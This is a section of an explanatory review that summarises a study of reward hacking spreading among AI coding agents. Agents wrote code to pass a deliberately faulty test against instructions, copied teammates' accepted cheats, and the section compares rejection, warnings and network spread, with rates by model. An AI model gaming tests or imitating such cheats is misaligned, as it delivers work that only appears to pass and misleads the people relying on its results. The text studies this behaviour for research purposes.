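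### When exposing a cheat spreads it

News of bad behaviour can lead agents to copy the offence, although everything so far assumes that it makes them avoid the offender. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong. The instructions told them not to write code just to get past a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it.

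Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions and see whether each had been accepted or rejected. Of those who saw a dishonest submission that had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat reduced later cheating but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34 percent) also cheated. That is much less than after an accepted cheat but well above the rate for agents working alone. In another experiment, copying fell from 96 percent to 68 percent when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author.

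Vaid offers two explanations. Accepting a cheat works as permission to cheat, and the cheat itself shows agents how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method. A free-rider's example doesn't teach anyone a new method, since players already know how to keep their points.

The results show that publicising an offence has a drawback that the donation game couldn't reveal. But they don't show that ostracism fails among agents, because the agents weren't playing a public goods game and the cheating took nothing from the others. Rejection also applied only to the code, so its author could carry on.

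Warnings from honest agents, which resemble gossip, worked much better than rejection if they came early. When the record held six unlabelled submissions, including one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. After the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. Warnings helped when they appeared in the team chat, but a note in the record next to an honest agent's code made almost no difference.

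Vaid also placed a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. By the last round, 30 percent of all agents were cheating when the honest ones stayed silent, and 12 percent when the honest ones posted warnings.

Most of the 20,111 agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. No one tested the remedy closest to ostracism, removing the cheat and its author from the team before the others see the code.
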